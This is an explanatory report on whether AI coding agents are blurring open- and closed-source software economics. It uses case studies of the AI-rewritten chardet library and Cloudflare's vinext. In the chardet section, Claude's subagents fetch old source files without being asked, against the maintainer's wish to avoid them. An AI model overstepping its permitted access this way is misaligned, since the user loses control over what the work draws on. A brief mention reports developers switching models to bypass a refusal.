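# Are Open-Source and Closed-Source Software Markets Converging Under Pressure from AI Coding Tools?

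## How open and closed software make money, and what convergence would mean

Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, use, change and share under a public licence. The best-known example is Linux, the operating-system core that runs most web servers. The owner of closed-source, or proprietary, software keeps the source code private or forbids its reuse, and sells copies or access, as Microsoft does with Word. The two kinds have coexisted for decades and fund their development in different ways.

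Since 2025, coding agents have unsettled both. These AI systems write, run, test and correct code with little step-by-step direction, which makes programs cheap to write, copy and rewrite. Some developers and investors conclude that the difference between open and closed software is disappearing. Judging whether they are right requires knowing how the two differed before.

### Costly to write, free to copy

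A serious program takes skilled people months or years to write, but each extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Competition pushes the price of ordinary goods toward the cost of making one more unit. For software that cost is roughly zero, and at that price the developers never recover the cost of writing the program. So anyone who wants to sell a program needs some way to stop others from copying it.

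Copyright is one way closed software makes money. According to Dricot's *Confiscating the Commons, part 1* (2026), programmers mostly shared their programs before copyright applied to software, and Bill Gates held an unusual view when he urged computer hobbyists in 1976 to pay for theirs. US copyright law has covered software since 1980, Takhteyev notes in an economics paper on open source. Even so, when the computer maker Franklin sold clones with Apple's software copied onto them, Apple sued, lost, and won only on appeal.

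Secrecy is the other way. A firm can ship only the machine-readable form of a program, or run it on its own servers and rent out access by the month, and a rival never sees the source code. Joost de Valk, who founded the website-software firm Yoast, describes what this did to prices. According to de Valk (2026), in *The agency case for open source*, sellers came to charge by what the program was worth to the customer, so that a tool saving a company $100,000 a year might cost $50 a month or $5,000. De Valk cites an industry report that puts the median gross margin of firms renting software to businesses at 77 percent. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.)

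Open-source developers gave up secrecy and most of what copyright offers, and found other income. Many gained a reputation. A maintainer, who decides what goes into a project and keeps it working, could use a well-known project to get a job or paid consulting work, though 60 percent of maintainers in a 2024 survey that de Valk cites were not paid for the maintenance itself. Red Hat sold support contracts for Linux, and WordPress.com sells hosting for the free WordPress program. Other firms, called open core businesses, publish a basic version as open source and sell closed additions or hosting.

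Employers also pay for a good deal of open-source development directly, by letting staff work on open projects. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports the results of a Linux Foundation survey of organisations from November 2025. Of 567 responses, 72 percent came from organisations that contribute in some form and 47 percent from ones that submit bug fixes. They contribute partly to save money. A firm that alters an open-source component and keeps the change private must reapply it at each new release, and the average respondent kept 86 such private versions, each taking about 60 hours of labour per release. The Linux Foundation depends on corporate support for open source, and people who answer its surveys are probably keener on the subject than most, so the percentages likely overstate how many organisations contribute.

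### Licences

A project's licence determines which of these sources of income it can use. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, lets people reuse the code in closed products. Next.js, a framework for building websites, uses the MIT licence. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, LGPL or AGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Linux uses the GPL. The AGPL also applies this requirement to firms that host a modified version for others without distributing it. A source-available licence lets people read the code but forbids some uses, usually competing ones, so it does not count as open source. HashiCorp moved Terraform, its program for setting up cloud servers, to a source-available licence in 2023.

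Copyleft can bring in money. According to *An open and shut case?*, the database company MySQL pioneered an arrangement in which anyone may use the code if they share their changes, and a firm that would rather keep its changes private buys a commercial licence. Cloud providers then put open-source businesses under strain by selling hosted versions of other people's open programs. Elastic and Redis, which make widely used search and database software, responded by moving to restrictive licences, and both later returned to open source under the AGPL (Bleasel, 2026, *The value of open source*).

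### Why large firms pay for free software

None of this fully explains why companies that answer to shareholders spend millions on code they give away. Joel Spolsky, who ran the software company Fog Creek, gave the standard explanation in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). A complement of a product is something people buy along with it, as drivers buy petrol for their cars. When the complement gets cheaper, demand for the product rises. A firm therefore gains by driving the price of its complements as low as competition allows, and it can do this by giving away software. Business software is a complement of consulting, so IBM paid for open-source business software as it turned into a consulting company. Sun and HP sold computers, so they paid programmers to improve Gnome, a free desktop interface. Today, Vercel gives away Next.js and sells a closed hosting service to run it on.

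Spolsky saw limits to the theory. He suspected that Netscape, which gave away its web browser and sold server software, had stumbled into the strategy without understanding it. He also warned that switching to a free program takes work, because users have to set it up, learn it and move their files. The makers of StarOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, were finding that even small differences between programs keep people from switching.

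The two markets depended on each other long before coding agents. Open-source code appears in 96 percent of codebases, according to research that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes, and the profits of closed products pay for much of the open code. Convergence would have to mean something more than this mutual dependence.

### What open source is worth

The most quoted figure for the value of open source comes from a January 2024 working paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated what it would cost to write the code again, because economists' usual method of multiplying a good's price by the quantity sold doesn't work when the price is zero and nobody records the quantity.

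They took their list of programs in use from two sources, which Wladawsky-Berger describes. Census II uses data from companies that scan commercial products for outside components at tens of thousands of firms, and BuiltWith uses scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package and converted the count into hours of work with COCOMO II, a long-established formula that The Stack explained. Multiplying the hours by wages gives a cost *c* for each package. Rewriting every package once would cost the sum of *c*, about $4.15 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion. They then multiplied each package's *c* by the number *n* of firms using it. If every firm had to rewrite everything it uses, the cost would be the sum of *n* × *c*, or $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The data exclude operating systems, so neither total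 includes Linux. The second total is about 2,100 times the first, so each dollar's worth of programming is used about 2,100 times on average.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, argues that firms would not all rewrite the open-source software they use if it vanished. Companies would start selling replacements, and most firms would buy them. An appendix to *The Value of Open Source Software* works out a version of this scenario, with one seller per package, and arrives at $177 million. Whitacre's objection seriously weakens that paper's headline claim that, without open source, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The paper's $8.8 trillion figure is still a fair measure of how much duplicated work sharing avoids.

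Both totals also rise and fall with *c*, which COCOMO II estimates in hours of human programming. If agents cut the cost of rewriting a package to a tenth, its value by this method also falls to a tenth, even though the package is just as useful to its users. Much of the debate over convergence is about whether that fall in *c* removes anything people were paying for.

### What coding agents can do

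On 17 September 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, described how its engineers had used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs the Copilot agent, porting it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the company could not have afforded the rewrite before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed batches of changes), and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Headline writers credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in AI usage charges, a framing that Jovanović (2026) contrasts with what the job involved in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, recalls that Spolsky in 2000 called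 starting again from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and lists GitHub's port beside rewrites finished or under way at Shopify, X and Discord. GitHub had the working original to check against and people reviewing the result, while an outsider copying a closed product would have less information to work from.

Broader measurements show the same trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) tracks the length of programming task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the best agents succeed on half of their attempts. That length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, though the test is not reliable for tasks that long. The cost of the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of one set of coding exercises fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight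 months later.

### The convergence claim, link by link

The full argument for convergence is that coding agents lower a program's replacement cost, meaning the cost of producing and maintaining a working substitute. Keeping code secret then protects its owner less, so prices fall. Licences also constrain people less, because they can rewrite the code instead, and publishing code becomes less profitable. Eventually open and closed vendors sell the same things, such as hosting, support and a trusted name. Hardly anyone argues for every step. Most advocates argue for one or two, and some would reject the conclusion.

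Philip O'Toole, who created the open-source distributed database rqlite, gives the best account of how coding agents lower the cost of replacing software. Anyone could always read rqlite's code, but O'Toole (2026) argues in *The source code was the moat. But not anymore* that the project was protected because a rival would have had to repeat years of work. After three days of using agents seriously, O'Toole thought that advantage had shrunk sharply, though not to zero. The same agents were also clearing rqlite's own backlog of features. Geoffrey Litt, who researches software that users can reshape for themselves, argued more generally in January 2025 that writing a program centrally and selling it to everyone makes economic sense only while code is expensive. If code becomes a hundred times cheaper, Litt argued, building software often becomes a better choice than buying it.

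In *Open Source in the age of AI*, John O'Nolan, founder of the open-source publishing platform Ghost, expects that competitors will soon rebuild successful closed products from their public interfaces about as quickly as they now rebuild open ones. *The Engine That Builds the Engine* (2026), by investors at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, treats code as a commodity and places the value in whatever system turns a request into working software. This may not change prices, since a vendor that loses its protection against copying can still keep its customers if they were paying for something besides the code.

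Copyright protects a program's text but not its behaviour, so a program written anew to do what another does may escape the original's licence. Until recently, such copies were rare because they took so much labour to write. randogoth (2026), in *Free, Not Open*, argues that AI removes most of that labour. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can now put any open-source code under any licence they like, or none. No court has yet ruled on the best-known attempt to relicense code this way, the AI rewrite of a Python library called chardet.

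randogoth describes an unwritten deal in which authors gave away code and users gave back attention through documentation visits, bug reports and sponsorship. When an agent stands between the code and its user, people keep using the code but stop giving anything back. Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, is the usual example of growing use and falling income. De Valk adds that maintainers earned consulting fees because their work was hard, and agents make it look easier. Agents could reduce the returns to publishing in this way even if nobody ever copied a closed product, because it is enough that people stop visiting the project. The effect is also narrower than the slogan suggests, since randogoth exempts programs such as Linux and the database Postgres, which the firms that depend on them build together.

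Hayden Bleasel, a developer who writes about open source, doubts the first step of this argument. Anyone could already copy an open program for free, so Bleasel sees its value in the trust that comes from readable code, users' ability to fix it, the community, the hosted version and the people who understand the problem. Agents make self-hosting easier and the ability to fix code more valuable, but they do not copy a community. Bleasel does accept the argument's point about licences, and would not rely on a licence for much longer as the main barrier to competitors.

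O'Toole and Bleasel agree more than their titles suggest, since both place much of the value in people. They disagree about what a rival must do after the first version works. Malo and colleagues list the costs of building your own software: writing, checking, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Agents have clearly cut the cost of writing. If they cut the other costs as much, O'Toole's worry spreads to most software; otherwise, Bleasel is right about everything except small tools.

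### Four ways to measure it

"Convergence" here means open and closed software becoming alike on four measures.

| Measure | Evidence for convergence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Closed products fall toward the full cost of using an open equivalent, including setup and upkeep | Closed vendors hold or raise prices, and customers renew |
| Access to source code | Closed firms publish code while open projects restrict it, and both settle on terms in between | Most programs stay fully open or fully closed |
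| Way of production | Small teams directing agents write both kinds, with few outside contributors | Open projects go on relying on many outsiders |
| Source of income | Both sides earn mainly from hosting, support or data | Closed firms still earn from the program itself, open projects from reputation and employers' paid time |

Change is easiest to find in how software is produced, but this is the weakest evidence that the two markets are converging. Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public code changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and GitHub, a closed firm, worked the same way on its port. But open and closed developers have long used the same programming languages and editors without their businesses becoming more alike.

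Price and income matter more and are harder to observe. A monthly subscription pays for both the program and its hosting, so we can rarely tell which of the two the customer values. A better test is how the price changes once a good free equivalent exists. The evidence so far is mixed. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025. Yet in a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with agents. The survey did not measure how much money was involved, and many small decisions not to buy could easily go unnoticed in a national total.

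Two other outcomes could be mistaken for convergence. In one, customers have agents write private tools that nobody sells or publishes, so open and closed programs both lose users without becoming more alike. In an example from Lightspeed, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy needed one function from PyTorch, a large open-source machine-learning library, and had an agent extract it into 150 lines so that he didn't have to install the rest. Falling use on both sides would be a sign of this outcome. Counts of new projects would not reveal it, because agents push those up.

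In the other, one side replaces the other. bexx::LOGGER's *Future of Software Is Open Source* predicts this for software that a community governs, and *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* (2026) argues more mildly that users will care more about the freedom to change their programs. If they are right, open and closed software will stay far apart, and users will leave the closed side. Install counts can help tell replacement from coexistence. Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, a commercial tool for testing connections between programs, went from almost no yearly installs to 75,820 on Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs. Postman's installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, to 139,258.

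## chardet: an AI rewrite changes a program's licence

Computers store text as numbers, and the same number can mean different letters in different encoding systems. The number for é in an old French file may mean й in a Russian one. chardet, a small library for the programming language Python, guesses which encoding system a file uses. Many other packages depend on it, and it has more than 130 million downloads a month.

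Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006, having translated it from Mozilla's C++ code. That code was under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, so chardet was too. In 2011 Pilgrim took down his online projects and accounts. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012, alongside a full-time job. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* counts nearly 700 changes by Blanchard and 48 by the next most active contributor.

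The licence frustrated Blanchard. In 2015 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, considered adding chardet to the standard library that comes with Python, but that library takes only permissively licensed code, so the idea was dropped. Changing the licence normally requires the consent of everyone who holds copyright in the code. Corbet (2026) quotes Blanchard lamenting in 2021 that there was no way to do it (*The relicensing of chardet*).

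At the start of March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic's Claude had written it under his direction. The new version kept chardet's name and function names, so programs that relied on chardet could get the new code in a routine update. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared online with a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that because Blanchard knew the old code thoroughly, the new version was a modification of it and the LGPL still applied. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave nobody extra rights, but Blanchard stood by the new licence.

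### Five days with Claude

Blanchard gives the fullest account in *chardet rewrite controversy*, which links to transcripts of every session. He wrote a list of requirements, including the same public functions, high accuracy, speed and no GPL or LGPL code. He then gave Claude an empty repository and told it not to look at the old program. The rewrite took five days, where he would have needed months alone. The result was about 4,000 lines of Python and, by his measurements, ran 41 times as fast as the old program.

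Claude did see some of the old code. On the first day its subagents, the helper processes it starts for smaller tasks, tried to list the old files, and Blanchard blocked them. He then pointed Claude to three old files that he had written almost entirely himself, so it could reuse facts such as which languages use which encodings. Two days later, without his asking, subagents fetched a 567-line file called universaldetector.py to see how some options behaved. The file contains the old program's control logic, including patterns that came from Mozilla. Blanchard admits that he had wanted to avoid this exposure. He adds that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, and that the project's history lists him as the last person to edit 510 of the 567 lines.

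Claude's training data also included chardet. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the program from memory, without web access, it gave a detailed account of the old design, but it left out several components, got a formula wrong and made up names for things that had none in the code. Blanchard concludes that Claude had learned the design thoroughly but had no reliable copy of the text.

### The similarity scores

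Blanchard's main evidence comes from two plagiarism checkers. JPlag breaks programs into tokens, ignoring names and layout, and looks for matching runs of tokens. Its average score divides the matches by the combined length of both programs, and its maximum score divides them by the length of the shorter one. Copydetect compares text fingerprints file by file.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average |
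|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The average in the second row is misleading. Version 6.0.0 added a lot of new material, including about 250,000 lines of generated language data, so the average fell sharply even though the detection code carried over unchanged. Blanchard himself regards 6.0.0 as a derivative that stayed under the LGPL. The much-quoted 0.04 percent for version 7.0.0 is low partly for the same reason, and 1.3 percent is the fairer figure. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens: some import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes unrelated to the code it matched.

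Copydetect found a little more overlap, about 10 percent between one old file and its replacement. The two files count zero bytes in a similar way and have similar tables of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any program doing this job would need both.

These scores rule out verbatim copying and copying with the names changed, but not translation. Corbet points out that a version of chardet in Lisp, a very different programming language, would score very low and most people would still call it a derivative. Pilgrim translated chardet 1.0 itself from Mozilla's C++ and accepted that Mozilla's licence came with it, yet the version-control program Git lists Pilgrim as the author of all 7,188 lines. Blanchard also reports that none of Pilgrim's lines survive in 7.0.0, down from 1,207 in 6.0.0. But Git records who committed a line, not where its content came from, so it lists Blanchard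 as the author of 3,931 lines that Claude wrote.

Comparing the two designs gives better evidence. The old chardet ran dozens of "probers" side by side, each testing the file against an encoding and keeping its own score. Version 7.0.0 runs twelve steps in order, and each step either gives an answer or removes candidates. Blanchard found the same general approach in detectors that Google, IBM and a Firefox developer had written separately, which suggests that programmers tend to arrive at it because of the nature of the problem. He is an interested party, but the code and transcripts are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

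### What copyright law asks

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea free, so it covers a program's text but not its behaviour. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the Free Software Foundation Europe, gives the example of lions loosely performing *Hamlet*. Anyone may use that idea, but Disney owns *The Lion King*. A program's structure falls between its text and its behaviour. Since *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), US courts have generally described the original program at several levels of detail, set aside whatever its purpose, efficiency or common practice dictates, and compared what remains with the allegedly infringing program.

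A copyright owner who sues must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar in its protected parts. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and the similarity between the two works. Someone who independently writes the same thing does not infringe.

Developers use a clean room to show that they wrote a program independently of the one it imitates. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. If the two programs look alike, the second team can show that it had nothing to copy from. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the built-in software of the IBM PC. The law does not require a clean room. Connectix copied Sony's PlayStation software while studying how to imitate it, and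 in 2000 a US appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use because the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

Blanchard concedes that he only approximated a clean room. He wrote the description after working with the old code for more than a decade, and Claude had been trained on that code. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, sees some value in putting an AI between the person who writes the description and the finished code. That would require an AI that wasn't trained on the original, but developers train general coding models on nearly all popular open-source code. Someone who uses such a model to rewrite a well-known open program therefore can't credibly deny access to the original, and the dispute depends on whether the new version contains any of its protected expression.

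The LGPL does not give Pilgrim a separate claim either. It lets anyone read the code and copy it privately, and if version 7.0.0 contains none of the old chardet's protected expression, Blanchard did not need permission under the LGPL to publish that version.

### Copies of closed programs

Using AI to copy a closed program is usually closer to a clean room, because the model is unlikely to have been trained on the program's source code. Copiers can watch what the program does and read its public documentation, as the makers of PhotoCraft, a free imitation of Photoshop, say they did. They can also decompile it, turning the machine-readable version back into something like source code. This used to take months or even years, according to Guadamuz (2026) in *Recreating Adobe*, but AI models have made it much faster. Decompiling involves copying the program, so it carries more legal risk than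 watching it run. EU law allows it only where a developer needs the information to make another program work with the original.

People who copy software often want to reproduce its interface, the names and formats through which other programs use it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java interface declarations in Android. It did not decide whether copyright covers such declarations. Drop-in replacements such as chardet 7 depend on reusing interface names.

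The EU's highest court went further in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). Without seeing SAS's source code, World Programming had written a program that ran scripts made for SAS's statistics software. The court held that the copyright rules for software do not protect a program's functions, programming language or data file formats. It also held that a licensed user may observe and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, even if the contract forbids it.

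SAS did better in US courts on its contract claim. Its licence forbade reverse engineering, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that World Programming had broken the licence. SAS won $79 million on this and related fraud claims, after the trial court tripled the jury's award. Its copyright claim in a separate US case failed in 2023. A closed-source vendor in the US can therefore lose on copyright and still win on contract, but only against someone who accepted its terms.

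AI companies may restrict copying too. Walled Culture cites reports from the end of October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had begun refusing some reverse-engineering work in Anthropic's coding tool, and that one developer switched to an older model to continue. It predicts that such limits will drive people to open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

### Was the new licence valid?

Pilgrim's supporters stress that the model had been exposed to the original code. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL and LGPL, said there was "nothing 'clean'" about a model that had ingested the code it was rewriting (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). That describes the process correctly, but if exposure alone made new code a derivative, nobody who had studied a GPL program could safely write a rival to it. The GNU project, which produced the GPL, itself rewrote the Unix operating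 system, and many of its contributors had seen Unix code.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, took the opposite view in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. He saw no current basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression from earlier versions in the new one or suggested another way the licence was violated. The best reply is that a proper search takes time. Bradley Kuhn, posting as bkuhn, said that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, was analysing the case and would need a long time to publish its findings. He advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

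Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting an AI-written program over legal risk if tests had verified its low similarity to other works. He compared AI to a blender that mixes human knowledge until nobody can trace the result to one source. That comparison doesn't fit a model that could describe chardet's internals from memory. His advice is still sound because it relies on the tests rather than the comparison, but it protects only people who run the tests and read the results.

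Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, thinks Fontana is probably right and calls this one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts. Meeker also doubts that rewriting a program to escape copyleft is usually worthwhile, since the rewriter must maintain a separate version and persuade people to trust it. chardet avoided both problems because Blanchard already controlled the name. According to ShiftMag, keeping that name was the real mistake, because he called the code independent while releasing it as the next version of the old program. Blanchard replies that under a new name, most users would have stayed on the slower version. Meeker adds that people may now associate the name with his work as much as anyone's, and worries more generally about copyrights that outlast their authors' involvement and pass to heirs who may not care about open source.

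On the published evidence, Pilgrim would probably lose a copyright case in the United States. Even Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer who argues that courts should compare designs as well as text, accepts that a program with a truly new design could carry a new licence. Pilgrim's stronger complaint is that the change broke with custom. Many contributors choose copyleft so that later versions stay under it, and here the maintainer they relied on dropped the copyleft licence.

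### Who owns code that a model wrote

Even if version 7.0.0 is not derived from the old code, Blanchard may not own the copyright in it. The US Copyright Office has looked for human authorship since at least 1965 and reaffirmed this for AI in January 2025. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that a picture with a machine as its only listed author gets no copyright. According to the FSFE, most EU governments take a similar view of wholly generated work but accept protection where the human contribution was significant. The UK and Ireland, however, have rules that can protect a computer-generated work without a human author.

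*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) presents a dilemma: either the new chardet derives from the old one and its MIT licence violates the LGPL, or a machine wrote it and there is no copyright to license. But a person can own any text they wrote that remains visible in the output, as well as their own selection, arrangement and editing of what the model produced. The Copyright Office does not consider prompts alone enough. Blanchard says he designed, reviewed and refined everything but did not write the code by hand, so he may own little of it. Having no copyright would hardly hurt him, because code in the public domain is free of the LGPL too. He later switched from MIT to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions, so that it would not matter how much of the code he owns.

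Whether copyright protects AI-generated code matters more for copyleft projects than for MIT-licensed ones. The MIT licence requires users to keep a copyright notice, and an author who can't enforce that loses little. Losing protection would defeat a copyleft licence's purpose, because anyone could put the code in a closed product without sharing anything. Large projects mix human-written and generated code, though, and the licence still covers the human-written part.

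A closed-source firm can still rely on secrecy, and its contracts bind customers whether a person or an AI wrote the program. But if its code leaks or ships to customers, someone who never agreed to its terms could copy the parts that copyright doesn't protect. A firm that has an agent translate its own human-written program, as GitHub did with the Copilot runtime, is in a better position than one that starts from prompts, because some of the original expression probably carries over. The same reasoning would help Pilgrim if anyone found expression from the old chardet in the new one.

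### Doe v. GitHub

In the leading US lawsuit over coding tools and open-source licences, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 because Copilot and Codex had been trained on public code and could reproduce it without the author's name, copyright notice or licence. The complaint includes examples of nearly verbatim output, which are also evidence against Perens's blender comparison.

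After two rounds of dismissals, one claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and two for breach of contract remained. The 1998 Act forbids people to remove or alter copyright information. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, decided on 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim under the Act. It reasoned that a tool that generates new code without a copyright notice has not removed a notice from an existing copy. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped notices from the code before training on it, but the court did not consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier.

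In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026), writing for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the ruling because it kept a narrow provision from becoming a broad new source of liability. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, warned against reading too much into it. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) also quotes Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative, who stresses that the district court has yet to decide whether the companies honoured the licences. None of the three claims was for copyright infringement, so the ruling leaves open whether generated code can infringe. No court has ruled on an AI rewrite like chardet's.

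### Copyleft after chardet

Copyleft has always relied on the effort of rewriting code as well as on the law. Corbet concludes that if telling a model to rewrite code is enough to remove copyleft, copyleft's future "looks even dimmer than it did before". Taylor Wessing reports that academics already call this practice "copyleft laundering". Meeker agrees that copyleft is dying but blames a long decline that began well before AI.

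chardet was an unusually easy program to rewrite. Version 6.0.0 had about 10,600 lines apart from its generated data, its task has a right answer for each test file, and old versions were available to check against. Linux has tens of millions of lines and must work with thousands of devices. Copyleft is in most danger for small libraries with good tests, and least for large programs that take constant work to keep up.

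Copyleft's decline would not by itself make open and closed software alike. chardet is still open source, but it lost the rule that kept modified versions open. If copyright weakens, closed vendors can still rely on secrecy and contracts, while copyleft authors have already published their code and have little besides copyright to rely on.

Some developers have responded by adopting copyleft licences. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own chips, had long published most of its own code under the MIT licence so that other systems could reuse it. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project moved to the GPL in November after finding people using AI to get around its licence. The GPL can't stop an independent rewrite, but it gives the project a stronger claim against anyone whose AI version stays too close to the original.

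## vinext: Cloudflare's AI-built copy of Next.js

In February 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, released vinext (pronounced "vee-next"), an open-source program that behaves like Next.js and runs on Cloudflare's servers. Unlike Blanchard, who used an agent to rewrite a program he already controlled, Cloudflare used one to rewrite a competitor's.

Next.js is a website framework that Vercel gives away to sell hosting. It extends React, a free library for building pages from reusable parts. Next.js matches each web address to a page, prepares the page on the server and caches finished pages for reuse. Bleasel describes Vercel's closed hosting service as built to be the best place to run the framework.

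Running Next.js anywhere else is awkward. Its build tool, Turbopack, turns a programmer's source code into files for servers and browsers to run, and other hosts must reshape those files before their servers can use them. Several hosts, including Cloudflare, had worked on a project called OpenNext to do this. Its developers had to reverse-engineer Turbopack's output, which changed unpredictably between versions. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, called the arrangement "a hack" in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*.

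Cloudflare also had a commercial reason. It sells a hosting platform called Workers, and *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* suggests that the company wanted more Next.js sites to run there. This is Spolsky's strategy of making a complement cheap, except that here a rival develops the framework.

### One engineer, one week and $1,100

Steve Faulkner built vinext with Anthropic's Claude. He directs the Workers platform and its staff of about 80, according to Cloudflare TV. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes spending a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and making the first commit on 13 February. By that evening, vinext could produce basic pages under both of Next.js's systems for matching addresses to pages. By the next afternoon it could display 10 of the 11 sections of Vercel's demonstration site, and by the third day it could deploy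 applications to Workers. Faulkner spent the rest of the week on unusual cases. By the end of the week, vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js 16 programming interface. The project took more than 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in Claude usage.

Faulkner would describe a task, such as one group of navigation functions, and Claude would write the code and tests for it. If the tests passed, the change was merged; otherwise, Claude got the error message and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the review comments. Some of Claude's changes looked right but didn't match what Next.js does, and Faulkner says he had to correct Claude regularly.

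The $1,100 leaves out Faulkner's time. It also didn't pay for a rebuild of everything in Next.js, because vinext is built on Vite, an open-source build tool that already handled much of the hard work, so Cloudflare didn't have to copy Turbopack. Even so, Cloudflare had tried to reimplement Next.js once before and failed, and Faulkner says teams at other companies had too.

Cloudflare tested vinext and Next.js on a site with 33 pages. With the newest version of Vite, vinext built the site in 1.67 seconds, compared with 7.38 seconds for Next.js, and sent browsers 57 percent less code. Faulkner warns that one site is not a representative sample and that the test didn't measure how quickly a live site responds. According to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*, Next.js is faster when a server starts cold.

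### Tests as a description of the program

Next.js comes with thousands of end-to-end tests, which run a whole application and check that it behaves as expected. Most such tests don't depend on how the program works internally, so someone copying the program can run them against the copy. Faulkner ported tests directly from the Next.js suite, and vinext had more than 1,700 small tests and 380 browser tests at launch, including the ported ones.

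For an agent, tests are better than documentation. Documentation leaves gaps, which a programmer fills by guessing or asking someone. A test passes or fails, and a failure usually shows where the result differed from the expected one. An agent can work through thousands of tests without a person reading the code, and nobody read most of vinext's code. Cloudflare relied mainly on the tests to check quality.

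Faulkner thinks three other conditions were necessary. Claude's training data was full of Next.js documentation and tutorials, Vite was a solid base, and models had recently become able to keep track of a codebase this large. The first condition makes popular open-source programs easier to copy, and so do their tests. Maintainers publish tests so that they and outside contributors can change the code without breaking it, but a more thorough suite also gives a copier a more complete description of the program.

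Two larger projects used tests in the same way. TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and its compiler checks programs for mistakes before they run. In October 2026 Theo Browne, a software developer, used AI agents to port the compiler from Go to Rust. Bleasel reports that the port passes nearly all of the compiler's conformance tests, which check that a compiler handles the language correctly. The code, pingdotgg's *ts-rust*, is labelled experimental.

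Estimates of the cost of Browne's port differ by a factor of 17. Antipov (2026), in *$24 047 за две недели. Claude переписал компилятор TypeScript на Rust*, reports that the port cost $24,047 over two weeks and produced a first working version after 10 hours, and that earlier models had failed at the task for months. TypeScript.fm (2026), in *Theo's $420K TS-Rust Port, bun check, and Deno Joins Cloudflare*, puts the cost above $420,000. The larger figure may include the earlier attempts, but this is unconfirmed.

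The other project was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust. In his post for Bun (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun's tests were in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could check the Rust version, and agents could do much of the initial port automatically (Willison, 2026).

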